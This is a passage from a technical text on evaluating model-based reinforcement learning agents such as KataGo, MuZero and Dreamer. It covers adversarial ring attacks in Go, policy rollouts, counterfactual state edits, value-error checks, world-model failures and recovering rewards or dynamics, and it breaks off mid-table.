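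Only after the adversary had produced games to study could a Go expert use the rules to find the last move that would have saved the ring in a lost game, and confirm it by playing out the alternatives. Wang and colleagues also composed a position in which Black can win simply by connecting any two black groups that White threatens to separate. A person can prove from the rules that this works, but KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black when it played the position against itself.

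### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the repaired network at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this defence for another year and tested two others.

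In the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the third, they tested whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. After each defence, they trained new adversaries.

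| Defence | Attack | Simulations | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as % of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to Dec. 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
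| | ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences failed against new adversaries, most of which still used rings. The shapes inside the rings had changed, but the differences are minor to a human, and someone who can defend against one version can defend against nearly all of them. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on, but not ring attacks in general. Training against adversaries also seems to have somewhat weakened its ordinary play. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it had started from.

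The transformer result needs more caution because this network had much less training than KataGo, and its adversary used more than four times as much computation as the network did. Still, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer, though it had never played one before, so the convolutional design is probably not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses. They also mention a separate 2024 experiment in which a hybrid of the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

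The "gift" attack exploits a different fault, which directly involves Go's rule against recreating an earlier position. The adversary arranges the board so that KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

### How far deeper search makes up for the value head

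In principle, search with the true rules corrects any error in the value head. With unlimited simulations every line would reach the end of the game, where the rules supply the score and the value head has no say. In practice, too, more search often helps. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games in which KataGo had used 1,600 simulations, went to the last position from which it could still have won, and let it search for longer:

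| Simulations | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Tseng and colleagues found an even larger effect in one case. The adversary trained separately against the nine-round KataGo won 81% of its games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

These ten positions came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 simulations. The final adversary had trained against far deeper searches, and its traps took longer to close. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million simulations, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance and the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations and gave it 1 billion simulations for each, but it chose a losing move in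 all five. Because they had picked positions where search had already failed once, we can infer little about how often it fails, but the results show that a thousand times more search may not be enough.

The reason, as in Atari, is that the search can cover only a tiny share of the possible continuations. If each player has about 200 legal moves, there are $200^8$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$, sequences of eight moves, and the heads determine which of them a billion simulations examine. When the value head rates almost every continuation as a certain win, its estimates do little to direct the search toward the one where the ring dies.

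The fall in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% probably also overstates how much search improved KataGo's judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, and those predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. When Wang and colleagues gave an earlier adversary accurate predictions, which took much more computation, it won all its test games against KataGo using moderate amounts of search.

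Chess programs do not need a value head for some endgames. Tablebases store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left, computed backwards from finished games. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) used tablebases for three to five pieces with an AlphaZero-style chess program. When a leaf position is in the tablebase, its score follows from the rules, and an observer can trace it to the final mate or draw. But a game starts with 32 pieces, so most decisions come long before the search can regularly reach such positions.

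Go programs can also settle certain positions exactly. KataGo includes an algorithm that identifies groups the opponent could never capture, even if their owner passed on every turn. Wang and colleagues used it to prevent early passing, by letting KataGo pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory secured by such groups. The first adversary then lost every test game. But the rule sometimes forced KataGo to play in places where either player loses stones by moving first, and another adversary learned to win that way. The algorithm could not settle the status of most rings, because the opponent could capture them, and KataGo had misjudged whether it would succeed.

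## Questioning a transparent model while the heads stay closed

A tester can run the heads without being able to interpret them. A transparent dynamics model makes their outputs more useful, because the tester can write down any state, including one the agent would rarely reach, and work out what each action leads to.

A tester can use a transparent model to find out what the agent will do from a given state, whether changing one detail would alter its action, and how far its value estimate is from the true value.

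### Rolling the policy forward

The tester starts from a state, runs the policy to get an action, runs the dynamics model to get the next state, and repeats. This rollout forecasts both the agent's behaviour and its consequences. In the forecast, the robot at the junction turns right, walks down the corridor and reaches the prize on the third step. If the policy samples its actions, the tester repeats the rollout many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

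Forecasting Dreamer's behavior takes one run of the actor per imagined step. MuZero chooses actions by search, so forecasting its behavior faithfully takes a whole search at every imagined step. Ten steps at the Atari budget take 500 simulations, and the last search extends well beyond the tenth step. Rolling out the policy prior alone takes less computation, but it forecasts the behavior of a different agent, which in Acrobot scores only a third as much as MuZero with search.

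In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this kind of forecast on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Two of their agents had no world model, so the researchers trained one alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy in it for five steps, and gave the rollout to a separate predictor network. The network predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. It was very accurate, and more accurate than a similar predictor for MuZero. The MuZero predictor got 40% right from the current state and action, and 87% when it also received the most visited line from MuZero's search. MuZero searches again after every move, so it can depart from that line.

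Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty tile blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The tile had no effect on the reward. The internal activations of the two agents without a world model didn't improve this prediction, probably because training didn't require the networks to represent the tile. The rollouts, however, predicted it accurately. A readable dynamics model can therefore reveal side effects that might not show up in the heads.

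The forecasts depended on a good model. When Chung and colleagues made the model much smaller, it let the agent push a box through a wall. They also made the game random and hid the player's exact position. With these changes, action forecasts from rollouts generally lost more accuracy than forecasts from the plans of agents that search. A policy running in a bad model receives states unlike any in its training, so it may act differently there than in the real game.

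Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team applied the same procedure to a two-armed robot in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They ran eight versions of the robot's policy inside a video-generating model, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged from each 8-second video whether the robot had succeeded. The simulated ranking of the eight versions nearly matched the real one, although the predicted success rates were lower than the real rates.

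Even an accurate forecast can't distinguish a robot that turns right for the prize from one that turns right at every junction.

### Changing one feature of the state

If the robot can see how large the prize is, a tester can tell those two robots apart by changing the prize and running the policy again. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize of $p$ points on the third step is worth $0.81p$. A robot that maximises its return therefore switches to the coin when the prize drops below $1/0.81 \approx 1.23$ points, while a robot that turns right everywhere never switches.

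The switch shows that the action depends on the prize but doesn't show what the network computes. If larger prizes are also brighter on the screen, a network that responds to brightness could switch at the same point. The tester could vary size and brightness separately, but that would show only which inputs affect the action.

A feature may still matter even if changing it doesn't change the action. Suppose a robot turns right whenever it sees either the prize or grey walls, and both are present. It will keep turning right if the tester removes only the prize or repaints only the walls. Only making both changes at once would reveal the dependence. Dreamer's actor also receives a memory of earlier steps, which may still contain the prize if the tester erases it only from the current image, so it's safer to replay the preceding steps with the prize missing throughout.

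In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran such queries on the Atari game Amidar, where the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates a value for each action and picks the highest, so one network serves as both heads. They wrote their own version of the game in which they could edit every segment and character.

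In one test, they filled in one segment before the game began. The agent then had slightly less to do, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment. The altered games weren't much harder in themselves, since agents trained on these two changes earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward. Amidar's rules were fully readable here, but nothing in them suggested that one filled segment would matter so much.

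The Gemini Robotics Team edited photographs of real scenes and ran the policy from the edited images. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the laptop on the scissors. In another scene, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. The robot did the same things when the team recreated the two hazardous scenes with real props. These tests show that the policy behaves dangerously in such scenes, but they don't show whether it fails to detect the scissors or detects them and closes the lid anyway.

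### Asking what would have had to be different

Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The user names the action they expected, and the model generates a state in which the agent would supposedly have chosen it. The forward and reverse models each had 25 million parameters.

If $d(s)$ is how often the agent's past experience contains state $s$, the probability that the reverse model learns for $s$, given action $a$ and next state $s'$, is

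$$P(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;d(s)$$

The formula includes both the policy $\pi$ and $d$, so the pictures can reflect the agent's choices, but they also depend on how often it visits each state. Suppose two states lead to the same result under action $a$. The agent visited the first 1,000 times and chose $a$ on 10% of the visits, and visited the second 50 times and always chose $a$. It therefore chose $a$ 100 times in the first state and 50 times in the second, so the reverse model gives the first state twice the probability, although the agent usually chooses another action in that state. Running the actor on the generated state would reveal this, but the study reports no such test.

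For the user study, Singh and colleagues built a small kitchen world in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and trained four agents to make coffee from a fictional recipe. They then changed something in each agent's world to make the agent fail. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have expected. The other 33 did not see these generated pictures. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

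| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction and trust, and less mental effort. They took about the same time per scenario (3.6 minutes, compared with 3.7).

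The first row is the most interesting for explaining a policy. The recipe didn't need the missing object, so a dynamics model would show that the agent could still make the coffee. But the agent failed without the object, and only one of the 33 people without pictures worked this out.

But the participants had to find what had changed in the world. Each agent had trained on one fixed layout, so a generated picture probably looked much like the original layout, and participants could have found the change by comparing the picture with the snapshot, without understanding the policy. A third group that saw photographs of the original layout would have tested this. If an agent had trained on many layouts, there would be no single original to compare with, and the pictures might help less.

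### Checking the value head against long rollouts

The value head's output is a prediction of discounted reward, so a tester can check it by adding up the rewards. From a state $s$, the tester runs the policy forward for $n$ steps, repeats this $K$ times and takes the average:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\, r^{(k)}_t, \qquad \text{value error} = v(s) - \hat V(s)$$

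A positive error means the value head overestimates. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) describes rollouts as the standard way to get a reference value, because in most domains nobody can compute the true value.

The rollouts must be long when the discount factor is close to 1. If every step pays the same reward, the fraction of the return that remains uncounted after $n$ steps is $\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.997$, it falls below 1% when

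$$n > \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.997} \approx 1{,}533$$

| Discount factor | Used by | Steps until less than 1% is uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | TD-MPC2 on Meta-World | 90 |
| 0.99 | TD-MPC2 on DMControl | 459 |
| 0.997 | Dreamer, and MuZero on Atari | 1,533 |

So the check needs rollouts of about 1,530 steps, roughly a hundred times as long as the 15-step rollouts used to train Dreamer's actor. A rollout can stop earlier if the episode ends. In Go and chess, which have no discounting, the tester plays each rollout to the end of the game.

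The 1% figure holds only for a constant reward. If the only reward comes at step 2,000, a 1,533-step rollout misses all of it. A tester who knows that no step's reward can exceed 1 point can still bound the missing part at $0.01 \times 333 \approx 3.3$ points. Bootstrapping from a shorter rollout would save time, but the check would then depend on the value head being tested. After 100 steps of a constant reward, 74% of the total would still come from the value head.

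One rollout isn't enough when the policy or the world is random. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls a single return a one-sample estimate and averages many continuations from the same state to reduce the noise. Earlier researchers sometimes used as few as 10 rollouts per state. In a win-or-lose game with even chances, 25 rollouts leave a standard error of 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500. For one Atari state, 100 rollouts of 1,533 steps require about 153,000 steps of the dynamics model. If MuZero runs 50 simulations at each step, the total is about 7.7 million simulations.

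The rollouts also have to estimate the same quantity the value head was trained to predict. MuZero's value targets come from games in which search chose the moves, so rollouts that follow the prior alone would produce a misleading error. Soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning method, trains its critic to predict reward plus a bonus for randomness, so *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) adds that bonus to the reference value. DreamerV3's returns contain only rewards, so its reference value needs no bonus. But if the rewards come from a learned reward predictor, the measured error mixes the predictor's mistakes with the critic's.

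Researchers have found errors this way, though mostly in simpler agents. Witty and colleagues found that when Amidar began from its normal starting position, their network's value errors were small and about as often positive as negative. In altered games, the network always overestimated value, and the changes that caused the largest overestimates also reduced reward the most. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compared critics' estimates with returns averaged over 25 trajectories in simulated control tasks. The critic of DDPG, a widely used method for continuous actions, noticeably overestimated returns in most of the tasks.

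A small value error doesn't show how the network computed the value. A rollout would confirm the robot's estimate of 4.5 for the first square of the right-hand corridor, but the network might have based this number on the distance to the prize, or it might output 4.5 for any square with grey walls. Removing the prize would distinguish the two cases. If the network still outputs 4.5, the value error is 4.5, and the earlier agreement was a coincidence of the training layout.

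A large error may not affect the decision. If the value head overestimates both turns by 10 points, their order stays the same. To find out whether an error changed the robot's choice, a tester has to compare the errors on both turns.

### When the model's answers are wrong

A learned model with a good decoder may be readable but wrong, unlike the rules of Go, which are both readable and correct. Some of the model's errors make the agent look safer than it is.

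*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) studied a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with the same type of recurrent world model as Dreamer. The agent had no actor or value head and chose its actions by scoring imagined sequences of up to 15 steps, so the study is about rollouts rather than heads. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to detect an obstacle ahead. They applied it to states the model computed from camera images, and then to states it imagined from there, using 100 sequences with obstacles and 100 without.

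The probe's success was measured by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random case with an obstacle higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| State | AUC | Average gap in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| From the real image | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| After 5 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

In a rollout like this, the obstacle may fade from the state before the car reaches it, and a tester would see a safe drive. Disagreement among the model's five separate prediction networks was supposed to warn of uncertainty, but it detected obstacles with an AUC of only 0.52. All five networks seem to have lost the obstacle in the same way.

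These results come from a single trained model (one random seed). The probe was also trained only on states based on real images, so it may work less well on imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would lower the score once, whereas the score kept falling. But the mismatch could also grow with every step, so retraining the probe on imagined states would be a better test.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined DreamerV3 and four similar agents, with one training run each. The models' rollouts looked consistent under the agents' own policies, but when a controller trained separately on the real game chose the actions, the ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and in other models the ball changed direction for no reason or the paddle disappeared. A new policy trained entirely inside DreamerV3's finished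 model scored −20.9 in the real game, where the original agent scored −5.5 and the worst possible score is −21. As with MuZero's model, the forecasts are least trustworthy for actions the agent wouldn't normally take.

A model's predictions can also fail to reflect a change that the tester makes. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) made the floor more slippery under a simulated walking figure controlled by DreamerV3. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the real reward dropped from about 650 to 200. The researchers also measured how far each step of movement departed from constant velocity. This departure depended on friction in the real simulation, but didn't measurably change in 64-step imagined rollouts. A tester who relied on those rollouts would wrongly conclude that the slippery floor made no difference. The test itself may be partly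 responsible, since the model received only five observations of the new floor, covering less than one full stride, and they may not have shown that it was slippery.

Comparing forecasts with real outcomes exposes some of these errors, but their direction varies. The Gemini Robotics Team's model predicted too few successes and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. *DreamTrue* (2026), by contrast, found that other robot models tended to turn failed grasps into successful ones. Those models' predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the improved model the paper presents. Good agreement for known policies also may not carry over to a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a new policy may visit new states or exploit a flaw in the model.

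### Situations that nobody tries

Even with a perfect model, testers see the agent's behaviour only in the situations they try. Amidar has 88 line segments, each filled or empty, which gives $2^{88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, patterns even with the enemies' positions fixed. If 1,000 random patterns revealed no failure, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all patterns cause one, but that could still be about $10^{24}$ patterns.

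Testers can look for trouble deliberately, but they have to decide what counts as trouble. The Gemini Robotics Team kept only scenes that contained a visible hazard, such as a knife or a hot object, and some ambiguity about how to act safely. A policy that did something dangerous in an ordinary-looking kitchen would have passed. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards rare events, such as an imminent collision, which the tester must describe in words. It finds these events more effectively than generating many random videos and keeping the best match.

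An adversary like the one that beat KataGo can find a failure without a description of it, but its training can settle on one weakness and miss another, as happened with the first adversary trained against KataGo.

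## What the dynamics, values and policy together say about the agent's goals

If testers knew an agent's goal, they could predict what it would do in situations they hadn't tried. A robot that turns right for the prize will turn left if someone moves the prize there, but a robot that turns right at every junction won't. A goal here is just a reward function that fits the agent's actions and its value head's scores. An analyst with a transparent dynamics model, the policy and the value head has three of the four quantities in the Bellman equation, and the fourth is the reward:

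$$V^{\pi}(s) = r^{\pi}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

A state's value is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. If the dynamics, rewards and policy are known, this gives one equation and one unknown per state, and with $\gamma$ below 1 there is exactly one solution. The true values therefore add no information to the other three. But MuZero searches with its learned value head, and Dreamer's actor learned from its critic. The value head and the critic can each differ from the true values. The difference can be measured with rollouts, but it is harder to interpret.

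### The reward that a value head implies

Putting the value head's output $v$ in place of the true value and solving for the reward gives

$$\tilde r(s) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The implied reward is the immediate reward that would make the value head exactly right for the given dynamics and policy. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, the head gives state A a value of 7 and state B a value of 10, and the policy always takes the agent from A to B. The implied reward is then $7 - 0.9 \times 10 = -2$, so the agent appears averse to A, even though the actual reward for the step out of A is 0.

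Now suppose that the policy reaches B only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in a worthless dead end. The implied reward is $7 - 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0) = -0.2$, so most of the aversion has gone, although the value head's outputs are the same. This can easily happen with MuZero because it has two policies. If its search always reaches B but its policy prior alone does so 80% of the time, the implied reward depends on which one the analyst uses. The search is the better choice, as it is for rollout checks of the value head.

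Even with the right policy, an implied reward of −2 may not be a goal. Changing any one of these five numbers would make the first case consistent:

| Number | In the example | Would fit the head |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step out of A | 0 | −2 |
| Value of A | 7 | 9 |
| Value of B | 10 | 7.78 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of reaching B | 100% | 78% |

Only the first row describes a goal. The next two describe errors in the value head, and the analyst can rule out the fourth by looking up the discount factor in the code. In the last row, the head's values would be right if the step to B failed 22% of the time, perhaps because the policy made more mistakes when the head learned them.

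Dreamer's training treats the whole gap as an error. The one-step surprise in its advantage formula is $0 + 9 - 7 = +2$, which equals the actual reward minus the implied reward. Training then raises the critic's estimate for A towards 9. If the gap shrinks in later saved versions of the agent, it was probably an error.

The formula gives an implied reward for any value head, even one with random weights, so an implied reward is not evidence of a goal. For example, KataGo's value head often predicted an almost certain win until just before the ring attack succeeded. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a fall from 0.98 to nearly −1 implies a reward of almost 2 for losing the ring. We can easily tell that this is an error, but only because we know that KataGo was trained to win.

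Small errors in the values also become large errors in the implied reward when the discount factor is close to 1, because the formula subtracts one big number from another. In the game that gives 1 point per step forever, every state is worth about 333.3 points at $\gamma = 0.997$, and the implied reward is correctly $333.3 - 332.3 = 1$. If the value head overestimates a single state by 1%, the implied reward there rises to 4.3 and the implied reward in the state before it falls to −2.3, so a harmless error would look like an attraction to one state and an aversion to the other. But an overestimate of 10 points in every state would add only 0.03 to each implied reward.

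### Why behaviour and dynamics don't determine the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that more than one reward generally fits the same optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good.

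Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and 0 to states where the episode has ended, and changes the reward to

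$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so all returns from a given state shift by the same amount and the best action doesn't change.

At the junction with $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing $\Phi = 4.5$ and $\Phi = 5$ for the two corridor squares, and either 0 or 4.05 for the junction itself, gives two new rewards:

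| | Original reward | Paid for entering the corridor | Fined for taking the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left to the coin | 1 | 1 | −3.05 |
| First step right | 0 | 4.05 | 0 |
| Second step right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third step, to the prize | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Return for turning right | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 |
| Return for turning left | 1 | 1 | −3.05 |

A robot that maximises any of these returns turns right and walks to the end of the corridor. Nobody could tell the three rewards apart by watching it for any length of time, or by examining the map of the junction, which is the same for all three. An accurate value head would distinguish them, because it would give the first corridor square 4.5 under the original reward and 0 under the other two, and the junction 4.05 under the second reward and 0 under the third.

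Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values $v$, exactly one reward fits:

$$f(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The formula is the implied reward for a single action, plus a term for the randomness bonus. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other $n$ are the values, one per state, which the policy does not constrain.

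They also prove that an observer who sees optimal behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a robot with the original reward goes left for the coin, while a robot rewarded 4.05 for entering the corridor still turns right. This method doesn't help much with a finished MuZero or Dreamer agent, whose heads learned under one discount factor. Someone would have to train a second agent on the same reward, and comparing the two would recover the training reward, which the developers already have.

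Another ambiguity arises when an action has random outcomes. Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards can be moved between the possible outcomes without changing their average. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to B and a 20% chance of leading to the dead end, a reward of 0 for both outcomes averages 0, and so does a reward of 1 for B and −4 for the dead end. If the floor becomes slippery and the chance of reaching B drops to 50%, the first reward still averages 0, but the second averages −1.5. Whether an ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on what the reward is used for. Either reward gives the right policy on the old floor, but the incorrect one may give the wrong policy on the slippery floor.

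### Futures that a single value can't show

Besides a reward, people often want to know what outcome an action was supposed to lead to. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that, in general, nobody can recover this after training from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the value of each action. In the paper's counterexample, an agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to a second fork where one exit gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Both branches are worth 2, so the Q-values are equal and don't show which exit the agent is heading for. The same argument applies to state values.

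An analyst of MuZero or Dreamer also has the policy, so a rollout can show which branch the agent takes. But the rollout doesn't show which futures went into the value estimate during training, and those can differ from the future in the rollout.

Yau and colleagues propose recording those futures as the agent learns. Whenever training updates a Q-value, their method makes a matching update to a "belief map", which stores how often the agent should expect to visit each state from then on, with later visits discounted. For a right turn at the junction, the map would contain 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the first corridor square and 0.81 for the second. Multiplying these by the rewards for the steps out of each square (0, 0 and 5) and adding the results gives the Q-value of 4.05. Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if the agent stores its values in a table and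 the Q-values and map both start at zero. The proof doesn't cover agents that use neural networks, though the team found the maps informative there too.

A blackjack experiment compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The weaker agent's map of expected outcomes gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explains why it stopped drawing early. Simulating the game forward with the real cards would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in the agent's estimates. Standard MuZero and Dreamer agents keep no such maps, and one can't be recorded after training has finished.

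### Recovering a dynamics model from values

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, June 2026) examines when values determine dynamics. Values for a single goal often don't. For example, in a maze with a single rewarded exit, the optimal value of a state is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the exit. The Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to.

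Learning values for a second reward can resolve this. Suppose that a right turn leads to either a grey or a blue corridor, both equally long and with the same 5-point prize. The Q-value of turning right is 4.05, however likely each corridor is. Suppose the agent has also learned values for a reward that pays the 5 points only in the blue corridor, and that turning right has a Q-value of 0.81 for this reward. The chance of reaching the blue corridor must then be $0.81/4.05 = 20\%$.

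Letcher and colleagues turn this into a method called P-learning. Q-learning adjusts Q-values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate dynamics model until the Bellman equation holds for all of the agent's goals. In a finite world, the unknown probabilities for each state and action satisfy

$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

where $M$ has one row per goal and one column per possible next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value of being there. If an action can lead to any state at random, the method needs at least as many goals as states to guarantee a unique answer. If every action has one certain outcome, a single goal is enough for almost any reward function, because it only has to give each state a distinct entry. Sparse rewards are exactly the kind that can leave ties.

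They tested the method in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares, by training new policies entirely inside the extracted models:

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result on two unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Every move works as chosen | 1 | optimal |
| Half of the moves veer to one side | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Four squares teleport the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

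The first version added random noise to the reward to break ties, so its result doesn't apply to an ordinary single-goal agent. The third version did better than the theory's worst case, which would need 68 goals.

They also trained agents for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, on only four target positions for the fingertip. The learned Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Part of that accuracy may come from the extracted model's form, because it starts out predicting almost no change from one step to the next. But policies trained inside the extracted model came close to optimal on three new tasks, and a model that predicted no change would have been useless for training them. One task was to reach a particular joint velocity, although the original agents' goals had all been positions.

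In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one agent was trained on position goals and another on velocity goals. The dynamics models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The agents may therefore have learned the same mistaken dynamics despite their unrelated goals, but the shared error could also have come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

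### Recovering a dynamics model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy alone is sometimes enough to estimate the dynamics. The agent in the paper takes a goal as an input. To estimate how often an action leads from A to B, the proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Either at most $k$ of the next 10 attempts succeed, or more than $k$ do. The agent has to commit to one of these goals with its first action.

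If the true chance is 80%, the probability of more than 7 successes is 68%, so a competent agent picks "more than 7". For $k = 8$, the probability of at most 8 successes is 62%, so it picks "at most 8". The switch at 8 out of 10 reveals an estimate of 80%. For an agent whose success rate on every goal of up to $n$ successive steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error is at most

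$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate could be off by 19 percentage points for $n = 11$, but by only 6 for $n = 101$. However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at immediate outcomes, even a perfect policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

In a test of the method on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely on some goals at every goal length tested. This violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to environments they only partly observe. For agents that randomize, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

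The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. If the agent is competent according to its own mistaken model, asking the same questions recovers that model instead of the true dynamics.

### When the heads and the explicit model disagree

The agents in these experiments learned without an explicit dynamics model. MuZero and Dreamer have one, but their heads can still reflect dynamics that differ from the model's. Both agents' value heads learned partly from real rewards, so they may account for events that the model predicts badly.

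Suppose the dynamics model predicts that A always leads to B, but the floor actually gives way 22% of the time and the robot ends up in the dead end. A value head trained on real returns would give A a value of $0.9 \times 0.78 \times 10 \approx 7$. An analyst who relied on the readable model would calculate an implied reward of −2 and might report an aversion to A. The −2 would actually come from the model's error about the floor, since the head's value correctly reflects the risk of falling.

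The reverse can happen if someone fixes the floor and updates the dynamics model by hand. The value head still gives A a value of 7 until it has trained on new experience, so MuZero's search would go on undervaluing routes that end at A, although every transition in its model was correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the heads may compensate for inaccurate models, which would be a disagreement of this kind. Researchers have also found look-ahead inside chess policy networks, so a policy network could plausibly hold predictions of its own.

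### What carries over to single-task MuZero and Dreamer agents

The methods for recovering rewards or dynamics depend on assumptions that a MuZero or Dreamer agent trained on one task mostly doesn't meet:

| Result | What it requires | Single-task MuZero or Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
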